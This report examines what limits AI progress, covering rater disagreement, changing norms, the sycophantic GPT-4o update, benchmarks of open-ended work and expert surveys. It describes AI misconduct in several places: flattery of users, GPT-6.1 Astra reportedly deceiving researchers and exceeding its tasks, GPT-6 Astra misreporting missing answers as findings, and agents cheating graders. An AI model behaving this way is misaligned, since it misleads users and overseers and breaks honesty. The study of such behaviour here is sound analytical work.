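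*VisionArena* (2024) describes a similar test with questions about images. When ties were excluded, experts agreed with one another 77 per cent of the time and with users 72 per cent of the time. OpenAI's contractors had agreed with one another about as often when they judged InstructGPT.

Disagreement limits how high even an ideal chatbot can score. Suppose most raters prefer one of two answers, and each rater votes with that majority with probability q, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both vote with the majority or both vote against it:

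agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If agreement is 77 per cent, q is about 87 per cent. A chatbot that always gave the majority's favourite answer would still lose 13 per cent of the votes, and could lead its rival by only about 330 points. For the same reason, a reward model that always predicted the majority's preference would match only 87 per cent of individual votes.

The limit is lower if some questions divide people more than others. If raters were unanimous on 54 per cent of questions and evenly split on the rest, two of them would still agree 77 per cent of the time, but the ideal chatbot would win only 77 per cent of the votes.

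The experts agreed more about Llama 2, which suggests that disagreement shrinks when one answer is clearly better. This limit matters most in comparisons of good models on questions of taste, where a real improvement may hardly change the score.

Collecting more votes can reduce the effect of voters' careless mistakes. *VisionArena* reports a correlation of 0.88 between scores based on expert votes and scores based on users' votes, although individual voters often disagreed. Lasting differences in taste remain however many votes a developer collects. If 60 per cent of users want brief answers and 40 per cent want chatty ones, a chatbot with one manner can please at most 60 per cent. To please both groups, it has to learn which manner each user wants.

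## Changing norms, withdrawn behaviour and delayed releases

A chatbot that learned every user's taste could still fall behind if those tastes changed after training. In the most radical version of this argument, Jobst Landgrebe, who runs an AI software company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that the rules of conversation change as people talk, so no sample of past conversations can represent the next one. If they are right, more text and computing power will not produce a machine that converses as people do.

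### The case that dialogue can't be learned

Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue in four steps:

1. No mathematical model can capture how people behave in dialogue.
2. A computer can only run mathematical models, so no program can reproduce that behaviour.
3. A machine with general intelligence would need to be able to hold a human dialogue.
4. Such a machine is therefore impossible.

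Nearly the whole argument depends on the opening premise, which they defend in several ways. Dialogue varies as much as human culture does, so nobody could collect enough examples. Much of its meaning is also implicit, and a transcript records what people said but not how they understood it. Finally, dialogue violates the assumptions behind the usual models of processes that unfold over time, such as the Markov property, where the next step depends only on the present one.

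In their example, something Mary says in the seventh round of a conversation reminds Jack of the third round, and then of an experience of his own that Mary knows nothing about. His reply makes sense to him but surprises her. It also changes the context in which they both understand what comes next, so the range of likely remarks keeps shifting.

Their book, first published in 2022, extends the argument from dialogue to organisms, weather and other complex systems. The second edition, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2025), keeps the same core argument.

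Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, restate it in statistical terms. A developer measures a model's error rate on sample data and assumes that the rate will be about the same in use. This is safe only if both sets of cases come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. They say that this never holds for human behaviour, because it is non-ergodic. In a non-ergodic process, an average over many cases can differ from what happens along a single path through time.

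They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5 per cent a round, but a typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. After 100 rounds, the average fortune is about 130 times the original stake, while a player with equal numbers of wins and losses has about half a per cent of the original stake left. They argue that, similarly, a good record on past conversations does not guarantee that the next one will go well.

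### What the argument gets wrong

The lack of a guarantee doesn't mean that a chatbot will fail. Suppose 99 per cent of its conversations come from the same distribution as its training data and 1 per cent are of an entirely new kind. If it fails in 2 per cent of the familiar conversations and in all of the new ones, it fails in just under 3 per cent overall. The distribution has changed, but the chatbot is still useful. Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that the change is large, but they don't measure it.

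A chatbot can also adjust to a conversation without retraining. Its parameters stay fixed, but its input grows with every turn, so Mary's remark from the third round is still in the input in the seventh. *Review of Landgrebe and Smith (2022)* (Simon, 2023) points out that handling context is the whole purpose of attention, the mechanism that lets a model draw on earlier tokens when it produces the next one. Jack's private memory is missing from the input, but Mary doesn't have it either. Landgrebe and Smith think she can cope without it because, unlike machines, she has intentions and a lifetime of experience.

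Simon also doubts that people cope as well as the argument requires. We deal with hurricanes and stock markets using rough approximations, including computer models, so a machine with equally rough ones might do as well as we do. The machine also doesn't have to copy any particular person, just as a simulated hurricane can behave like hurricanes in general even if nobody can predict exactly where a real one will reach land.

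In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) objects that Landgrebe and Smith's book shows at most a practical impossibility with current mathematics. They answer that they never demanded a perfect copy of the mind, and that thermodynamics limits what mathematics can model. But they assume that useful conversation requires a model of the whole system that produces it.

Some of their claims now look wrong. In 2019 they wrote that reinforcement learning couldn't produce convincing conversation because nobody could define a meaningful reward for it. Within three years, OpenAI had trained InstructGPT with a reward model that captured one group's preferences imperfectly but still made the answers much more useful.

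Landgrebe and Smith also expected most people to notice quickly that they were talking to a machine. Judges have since failed to pick out GPT-5 reliably in 15-minute text conversations, which refutes that expectation. But the test Landgrebe and Smith set was much harder. It required a machine to speak aloud, see the other person and keep a conversation going for any length of time, without the person making any special effort. The text experiments don't show whether a machine could pass that test.

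In 2026 they replied to the benchmark evidence by arguing that many scores are unreliable. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems from a popular coding benchmark, which found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent. This is a fair objection to those scores, but it doesn't apply to live conversations, which have no answer key to memorise. They also predict that models won't cope with sequences of tokens that were absent from their training text. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's models producing new mathematics.

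The argument supports only a more modest claim. A model learns from people's past judgements, and people may judge differently by the time they use it. This matters more when judgements change quickly.

### Rising expectations on Chatbot Arena

The best measurement comes from *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), which analysed about 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. Chatbot Arena hides the models' names until after the vote and lets people say that both answers are bad.

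For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, against an average of 17.1 per cent. The share rose in all 14 pairs that had many votes in both years, from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent overall.

New voters don't explain the whole rise. When the team followed individual voters, identified by network address, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. People who joined later were also harsher in their first recorded vote. Adjusting for the language, content and difficulty of the prompts barely changed the result, so harder questions are unlikely to explain much of the rise. On easy English requests with a single exchange, the share still rose by 1.30 points a month. The voting records didn't include the prompts themselves, so what people asked may have changed in ways the adjustment missed.

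Voters became harder to satisfy without changing their minds about which models were better. When they chose a winner in 2024, they picked the stronger model about two-thirds of the time, with no trend over the year. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes, and an overall average can hide opposite changes in different pairs of models. Still, voters seem more likely to have raised their standards for the same qualities than to have started wanting a different kind of answer.

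Expectations rose about as fast as the models improved. An average model on the site in August 2024 would have been expected to score about 78 per cent against an average one from May 2023. Yet 20.6 per cent of votes across the whole site were "both are bad", compared with 19.4 per cent at the start.

The behaviour explanation predicts that people will like an unchanged model less over time, and they did. But a developer could respond by building a better model, which might take only more data or compute. The vote also records a single verdict on the whole answer, so it can't show whether people had changed their views on, say, flattery or refusals.

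Developers can correct for rising expectations by keeping some old models in their tests. For each of 18 unchanged models, Chen and colleagues used votes on other unchanged models to estimate the monthly drift, then subtracted it. This reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A laboratory that did the same could tell whether its model had become worse or its users had become more demanding.

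### Changing text and changing minds

*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) finds that the distribution of web text changes strongly over time by many statistical measures. Tests of 19 open models on 12 benchmarks showed that recent results predicted near-future performance better than older results did. Landgrebe and Smith are therefore right that training data and later data differ. But recent results would not have predicted performance any better than old ones if each new situation bore no useful relation to the past.

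Changes in moral judgements are harder to measure because people are inconsistent even over short periods. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The analysis covered 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six of them came up twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs.

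Some of the variation in people's answers is random. Suppose someone departs from their usual answer to a yes-or-no question one time in ten, at random. Two of their answers will then differ 18 per cent of the time, even though their values haven't changed. A real change in 5 per cent of their judgements over a year would be almost invisible against that variation, but a change of that size would be easier to see in a large group. If 10,000 people answer the question, random variation moves the share answering yes by only about half a percentage point. However, changes don't show up in that share if as many people move towards yes as towards no.

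Some of the inconsistency was systematic. When Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple model to each person's choices in each session, the models for sessions further apart agreed less. Some people took fewer factors into account as the study went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of the task. A developer should follow a considered change of mind but ignore a change caused by fatigue, and the choices alone don't show which occurred.

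Models seem to reflect the norms of the period they were trained in. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compared the opinions of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 with answers from successive waves of surveys. The models matched recent opinion better than older opinion. Two suggested reasons are that the people who supply training feedback hold present-day views and that the internet has made recent opinions easier to collect. If the pattern continues, the opinions of a model that nobody updates will gradually become outdated.

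*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned mainly from text written before the Covid-19 pandemic and might repeat assumptions about remote work that many people have since dropped. The paper notes that researchers have done a lot of work on updating models' facts but much less on updating their values.

*ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies this with 18 versions of Meta's Llama 3, two sizes for each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Each model is trained on text from its century and stands in for people of that time. The paper sets AI systems three tasks. In the first, the system has to keep up with the stand-ins' values as they change from century to century. In the second, it has to predict how those values will change. In the third, the stand-ins also learn from the system's output, so the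 system can alter the values it is supposed to follow.

The last task represents a real complication, because hundreds of millions of people use chatbots and may pick up views from them. But each step in these tasks lasts a century, so they are little help in judging whether a chatbot goes out of date from one quarter to the next. Llama 3 had also learned from modern web text before the team trained it on old books, so its thirteenth-century version may not reflect the views of that period well.

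### How far behind would a chatbot be?

None of these studies gives a yearly rate at which norms of conduct change, so the following figures are hypothetical. Suppose 5 per cent of the judgements that a chatbot relies on change each year, and its developer brings it fully up to date every three months. Just before each update, 1.25 per cent of those judgements would be out of date, and the average over time would be about 0.6 per cent.

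In practice, the feedback used for an update is already some months old when the update comes out. If r is the share of judgements that change in a year, T is the time between updates in years and L is the age of the feedback at release, then

average share out of date = r × (T/2 + L)

| Judgements changing per year | Time between updates | Age of feedback at release | Average share out of date |
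|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 months | none | 0.6% |
| 5% | 3 months | 6 months | 3.1% |
| 5% | 12 months | 6 months | 5.0% |
| 20% | 3 months | 6 months | 12.5% |

With these numbers, old feedback does more harm than infrequent updates. Moving from quarterly to monthly updates would reduce the 3.1 per cent in the second row only to 2.7 per cent, while halving the age of the feedback would reduce it to 1.9 per cent.

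A low average rate of outdated judgements can hide larger problems. If a long conversation or task involves 50 judgements, and each independently has a 0.6 per cent chance of being out of date, the chance that at least one is out of date is about 26 per cent. The changed judgements may also be the ones people care about most, such as how to respond to someone in distress. The formula also assumes that every update works, but an update that corrects one habit can introduce a worse one.

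The formula also assumes a single right answer for the developer to catch up with. If users disagree, some of them will find the chatbot's behaviour wrong even on the day of an update. If the rules change within a conversation, as Landgrebe and Smith believe, no schedule of updates will be fast enough, and the model has to pick up the change from context.

### The flattering GPT-4o

The best-known failed update was a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI released on 25 April 2025. Users soon found that it flattered them and praised obviously bad ideas, a problem that had little to do with changing norms. Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's written instructions to reduce the flattery, then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

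According to OpenAI, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward that had kept flattery in check. The new version did well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

OpenAI's published rules already prohibited sycophancy, so the model violated a norm that had not changed. It failed partly because people may rate an answer highly when they read it and regret it later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) found that participants often revised their ratings after acting on a chatbot's answers, especially their ratings of accuracy and relevance. Collecting more thumbs-up ratings of the same kind would not have helped, because they would have had the same bias.

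This is good evidence that reliable judgements of conduct are scarce, which is one part of the behaviour explanation. It is only weak evidence that conduct limits the pace of progress, because OpenAI fixed the problem within days and the earlier model had lost none of its abilities.

### The objections to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o and several other models in ChatGPT with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold and curt, and some said they had lost a companion. OpenAI quickly restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and about a week later it made GPT-5 warmer.

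Users objected to excessive warmth in April and to too little in August. These complaints probably came from different people, rather than from a norm that reversed in less than four months. People who had enjoyed GPT-4o's manner had reason to protest when it disappeared, unlike those who had disliked its flattery. Without a survey of the same users in both months, nobody can rule out that some of them changed their minds.

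No single personality could have pleased both groups. OpenAI had launched GPT-5 with a few optional personalities, and it expanded the options that November. Letting people choose takes little compute compared with training a new model. But a company may not want to offer a flattering personality, even to users who would pick it.

### Rules that companies publish and revise

Developers now write down much of the behaviour they want from their chatbots. OpenAI published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026 with a much longer document that explains the reasons behind its principles.

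A revision doesn't necessarily mean that society's norms have changed. In February 2025, OpenAI told its models to be more willing to discuss controversial subjects. This may be the closest of these examples to a changed norm, but people disagreed before and after about how cautious chatbots should be, and the company may simply have moved towards one side. The principles it added later in 2025 for users under 18 reflect the different needs of different groups, and most people would have accepted similar rules for teenagers years earlier. Other revisions cover situations the earlier rules didn't address.

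Written rules are the best answer to the worry that a model's norms are frozen when training ends. A developer can add a new rule to the instructions the model receives with every conversation, as OpenAI did on the third day of the GPT-4o episode. But getting a model to follow a rule is much harder than writing one. OpenAI already had a rule against sycophancy when the April update made the model break it. New instructions only reduced the problem, so OpenAI had to restore an older model.

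### The delay of GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company confirmed it would not release the model, for safety reasons. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model had ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

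Honesty and staying within a task are old requirements, so this was another failure to meet a fixed norm. But OpenAI may have raised its threshold for meeting that norm. It said in November that stricter requirements were slowing its releases, and it is unclear whether GPT-6.1 Astra would have passed the earlier ones. Even if it would have, enforcing an old norm more strictly is different from users changing their minds about what the norm should be.

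The delay slowed the release more clearly than it slowed progress in what OpenAI could build. Gangwar writes that GPT-6.1 Astra was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September, especially at working without human help. If it was, OpenAI already had the more capable model when it cancelled the launch. A chart of released models would not show that advance in October, because no new Astra model came out that month. Users got their next Astra model about a month after the planned date.

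A delay can still slow capability progress indirectly. Researchers and chips used to correct one model's behaviour are not available for developing the next, and the correction may carry an alignment tax. A laboratory that releases a model late also loses revenue and feedback. OpenAI's two-month gap between Astra releases suggests that these effects were modest, but a single delay is not enough evidence to predict how they would grow if every model needed similar repairs.

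Conduct and capability are also harder to separate in a model that works alone than in one that answers questions. A rude answer can still be useful, but people can't safely leave a model to work for hours if it may deceive them or open applications without permission, however well it performs the individual steps. If the reports about GPT-6.1 Astra are accurate, its conduct limited its ability to work alone, which was supposed to be its greatest improvement.

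## Progress on checkable work and on open-ended work

On 18 October 2026, after OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, the company's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. A version in Lean, a language that lets a program check every step, followed a day later, and OpenAI published both in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). In December an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology, and the main result was again proved in Lean. Ordinary mathematics tests can hardly measure such models any more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name scored 98 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a set of research-level problems.

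Models of the same generation do much worse at work that only a person can grade.

### Six models at Epoch AI

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work and graded the results by hand. The graders used rubrics (lists of separate criteria) and applied the standard they would expect of an employee. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model.

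No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two are roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Two Claude models did match a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes two such failures from an earlier round in October. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget too low, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too cluttered to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style.

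The criteria a model meets may be the easy ones, so a score of 65 per cent doesn't mean it is two-thirds of the way to doing the job. But "no task" also understates what models can do. Epoch AI dropped a basic chart-making task from the study because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, so the study leaves out work that models have already taken over. If the two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best score also rose from 65 per cent for Fable 5.1 to 82 per cent for Fable 5.2 in about a month, while OpenAI's stayed at 65 per cent.

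Models that tie on the index can still have different strengths, because it combines several subjects into one score. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits the index by subject for the previous models. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. A lead in mathematics may therefore offset weaknesses that matter more in office work.

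### Code that a maintainer would accept

Programming is partly checkable and partly open-ended. Automated tests can check whether code runs correctly, but the maintainers who decide which changes to merge into a software project also care whether the code is thorough and fits the rest of the project. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark based on the maintainers' decision. The coding company Cognition published a harder version in October.

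For Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers each spent over 40 hours per task writing realistic requests and grading criteria for projects they maintain. The requests are informal, and a model has to infer much of what the maintainer wants. For example, if a request mentions a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough programmer fixes both. Some criteria are blocking, so a solution that fails any of them scores zero.

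| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

In November Anthropic reported 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, the best score in its comparison. The score is an average over weighted criteria, not the share of the model's changes that maintainers would merge.

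Some of the drop between versions comes from harder tasks rather than poor judgement. The new tasks have 43 per cent more blocking criteria and need larger changes. A model that meets each blocking criterion 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would meet all seven in 48 per cent of tasks but all ten in only 35 per cent. The standard is also stricter than maintainers' everyday practice. In 80 per cent of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, often because reviewers had found problems with unusual cases. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* gave the previous version the verdict "Not enough info".

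### Is the gap growing?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents had written. That is good evidence of a gap, but to show that it is growing, they would need to compare performance on both kinds of work over time.

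Epoch AI found that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived, mostly on measures of programming and mathematics. It warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that people confuse being worse at a task with improving slowly at it. On a benchmark of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 completed none in March 2026, and GPT-6.2 completed about 16 per cent by November. On another benchmark, models rate more than a thousand arguments in philosophy and AI safety, and their ratings have moved steadily closer to experts' ratings. If the trend since 2023 continues, they will match the experts in the first half of 2028.

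*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also adds more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. One task was to design new evaluations of AI systems. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. But some newer models, such as Opus 5.5, had reached "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

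Todd is right that open-ended skills are improving, but some of the examples are easier to check than they seem. One benchmark of "research taste" measures how much compute a model's experiments need to reach a given result, which a program can count. The test on philosophical arguments compares a model's ratings with scores that experts had already given, and rating an argument is different from producing a good one. These examples show fast progress on work that somebody has found a way to score, but they are weaker evidence of progress on other work.

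### What a checker does

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and one of the mathematics experiments described earlier required about 1.6 million. A program can easily supply that many. A person spending ten minutes on each attempt would need about 273,000 hours, or 150 years of full-time work.

A checker is just as useful after training. If a model proves a theorem in 1 per cent of its attempts, 500 independent attempts give it a 99 per cent chance of at least one correct proof, which Lean can identify. If 1 per cent of a model's drafts of a strategy memo are good but it can't tell which, picking at random from 500 drafts still gives only a 1 per cent chance of a good memo. Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so letting them pick the draft may not help much. Extra compute may therefore do little for open-ended work without better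 judgement.

Grading has to be accurate as well as easy. People tend to reward answers that look good, as OpenAI found when user ratings helped to make GPT-4o flattering. A grading program rewards whatever passes its test. Suppose a model solves a hard coding task honestly in 2 per cent of attempts and tricks the grader in another 4 per cent. Two-thirds of the rewarded attempts are then cheats, and training makes the cheats more likely as well as the honest solutions.

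Gray Swan, a security start-up, measured how often this kind of behaviour occurs in finished models. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, the share of runs in which an agent cheated was:

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The high cheating rates are what one would expect if developers had trained models against graders that could be tricked, though the tracker doesn't establish the cause. The low rates suggest that developers can largely prevent cheating, at least in scenarios like these. Cheating also doesn't explain the whole gap, because GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least but did much worse than Fable 5.2 at Epoch AI's work.

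### Training with rubrics and model graders

Developers have tried to make open-ended work more checkable by breaking a judgement into parts. An expert writes a rubric, and a language model decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward can then be

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

where c is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and w is the weight of that criterion. Suppose a rubric for a research memo gives 5 points for identifying the main finding, 3 for correct figures and 2 for keeping to the length limit. A tidy memo that misses the main finding scores 0.5. Training could raise the average score a good deal by teaching the model only the easier criteria. If the expert makes the main finding a blocking criterion, such a memo scores zero. But if every attempt misses the finding, the model again has nothing to learn from.

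In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared this method, in medicine and science, with training in which a model grader gave each answer an overall mark. The best version of the rubric method did up to 31 per cent better, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, and 7 per cent better on a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. HealthBench also uses rubrics and a model grader, so the larger gain may partly reflect practice at satisfying that kind of grader. The smaller gain is more convincing because the science questions have fixed answers.

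A reward model can also be used to train reasoning. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, models with 7 or 8 billion parameters learned to write out their reasoning before answering ordinary requests, and a reward model scored the answers. They scored 3 to 7 points higher on three chat benchmarks than models trained with standard RLHF, and 1 to 3 points higher on tasks such as creative writing. The chat scores again came from model graders.

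Gains from reinforcement learning can carry over to a more demanding test and still leave a model far behind the leader. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model made by giving Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more reinforcement learning. The extra training added 5.8 points on FrontierCode 1.1. SWE-2 also beat Kimi K3 by 6.2 points on the more demanding version 2.0, which came out about six weeks after SWE-2, so the improvement wasn't limited to the older test. But SWE-2 trailed GPT-6 Astra by only 3.3 points on the older version and by 18.9 on the newer one, where most of Kimi K3's original gap remained.

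### Missing data, long tasks or unclear standards

If the gap comes from missing data, enough expert judgements should close it. The medical results and SWE-2 both suggest that more training of the right kind helps. The judgements take a lot of experts' time, but a laboratory can reuse them. If it made 64 attempts at a task in each of five training runs, 40 hours of a maintainer's time would come to 7.5 minutes per attempt. Fable 5.1's cluttered chart is slight evidence against the data explanation, because the model had plenty of examples to follow. But examples in a prompt are a much weaker test than training on graded work. The strongest support for the data explanation would come from an experiment that held compute fixed and added several thousand expert-graded tasks in one field, if new experts who had not written the rubrics then saw the gap close.

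Perhaps open-ended tasks are simply longer, and developers can't yet afford the compute to train on them or run them well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its agents perform on the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents completed 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours and 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference (running finished models). Tests can catch many faults in such code, so difficulty in checking the work is unlikely to be the only problem.

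In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), commentator Ramez Naam also finds that models handle much shorter tasks in practice than benchmarks suggest. He uses benchmark scores to estimate the length of task that a model should complete 80 per cent of the time. His estimates are 33 times the length seen in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times that seen in Google's. These ratios rest on an extrapolation from one index to another, and real tasks differ from benchmark tasks in more than length. In an older study of freelance projects, Scale AI (2025) found that 45.6 per cent of the failed submissions it analysed were below professional quality and 35.7 per cent were incomplete or malformed. Such incomplete or malformed work is what one would expect when a model loses track of a long job.

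Task length can't fully explain why models do better on checkable work than on open-ended work. They have found long, difficult proofs but are still worse than people at rating a philosophical argument, which is a short task. If compute is the bottleneck, a model with ten times the compute per task should catch up with people even without new expert judgements. If it only produced more drafts and still chose badly among them, compute would not be the bottleneck.

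The remaining possibility is that nobody can specify the standards well enough to train for them. Cognition says that models have trouble inferring what users want and respecting unstated constraints, which fits this view, but its maintainers were able to write the criteria down. The standards for code therefore seem possible but costly to specify, which is closer to the data explanation. Taste in research or design may be different. If models scored better on the rubrics they trained on but new experts saw no improvement, the rubrics would have missed what mattered. If the new experts also disagreed about which work was better, buying more of their judgements would not settle what the model should learn.

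## What researchers and outside assessors say limits progress

Some researchers have asked their colleagues which inputs drive AI progress, and METR has studied the question inside an AI lab. The conclusions can sound contradictory. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and five days later a panel of experts warned that scaling was running into its limits.

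### What surveys found

For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in the autumn of 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. One question asked them to estimate how much slower AI would have progressed over the past decade if only half as much of a given input had been available. The inputs were researchers' effort, the fall in the cost of computation, work on larger and more available training datasets, funding, and progress in algorithms.

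Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed progress most. They expected the smallest effect from halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms. But they considered every input important and rated them fairly evenly. Grace and colleagues took this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing is the dominant driver.

The wording may also have favoured compute. For computing costs, "half" meant half as far on a logarithmic scale. If costs had fallen sixteenfold, respondents had to imagine a fourfold fall, which would leave computing four times as expensive as it became, whereas halving funding changes it only by a factor of two. The inputs also overlap, since a laboratory with less money buys fewer chips and less data. Some respondents may have misunderstood the question, because surprisingly many answered that halving an input would have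 made no difference or would have stopped all progress.

The list had no entry for judgements of conduct, so the question can't test whether engineering human-like behaviour limits progress. A separate question described the worry that advanced AI will do exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. Of those who answered, 57 per cent called this problem harder or much harder than other problems in AI, but their answers don't show that they thought it would determine how fast AI progresses.

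An earlier survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), addressed bottlenecks more directly by asking how unlimited computing resources would change the rate of progress. Of the participants, 51.2 per cent expected the rate to at least double. So most thought compute was holding research back, but unlimited compute is too extreme a case to show how much another doubling of compute would help.

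The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a society of AI researchers, asked about artificial general intelligence in the survey for its 2025 panel report. Of 475 respondents, 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce it. Someone could hold that view and still think that more compute would improve next year's chatbot more than anything else would. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning and long chains of reasoning count as current approaches.

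### One panel and one laboratory

Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) asks a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. The Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge chaired the 12-member 2026 panel. According to Smith's (2026) summary, *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, the panel credits scaling with the main advances of the past five years, but says that scaling is now running into data and compute constraints, which are moving the frontier towards reasoning and inference compute.

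*Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that new high-quality data is running short and compute for frontier models costs too much, so the study's panel expects developers to rely more on better algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. The panel says the next five years should be as surprising as the last five if the current pace continues, and it does not predict that progress will stop.

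METR studied one company, Anthropic, from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to about two and a half full-time people, who worked there for eleven weeks from mid-August. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. According to METR's report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team also saw metrics on pretraining and reinforcement learning and forecasts for a future model. But METR did not have free access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models, as Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

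METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own capability index, AECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times.

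When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, making the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current speed-up. It also saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck over the following 12 months. Outsiders can't check the finding about bottlenecks, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of several specific ones.

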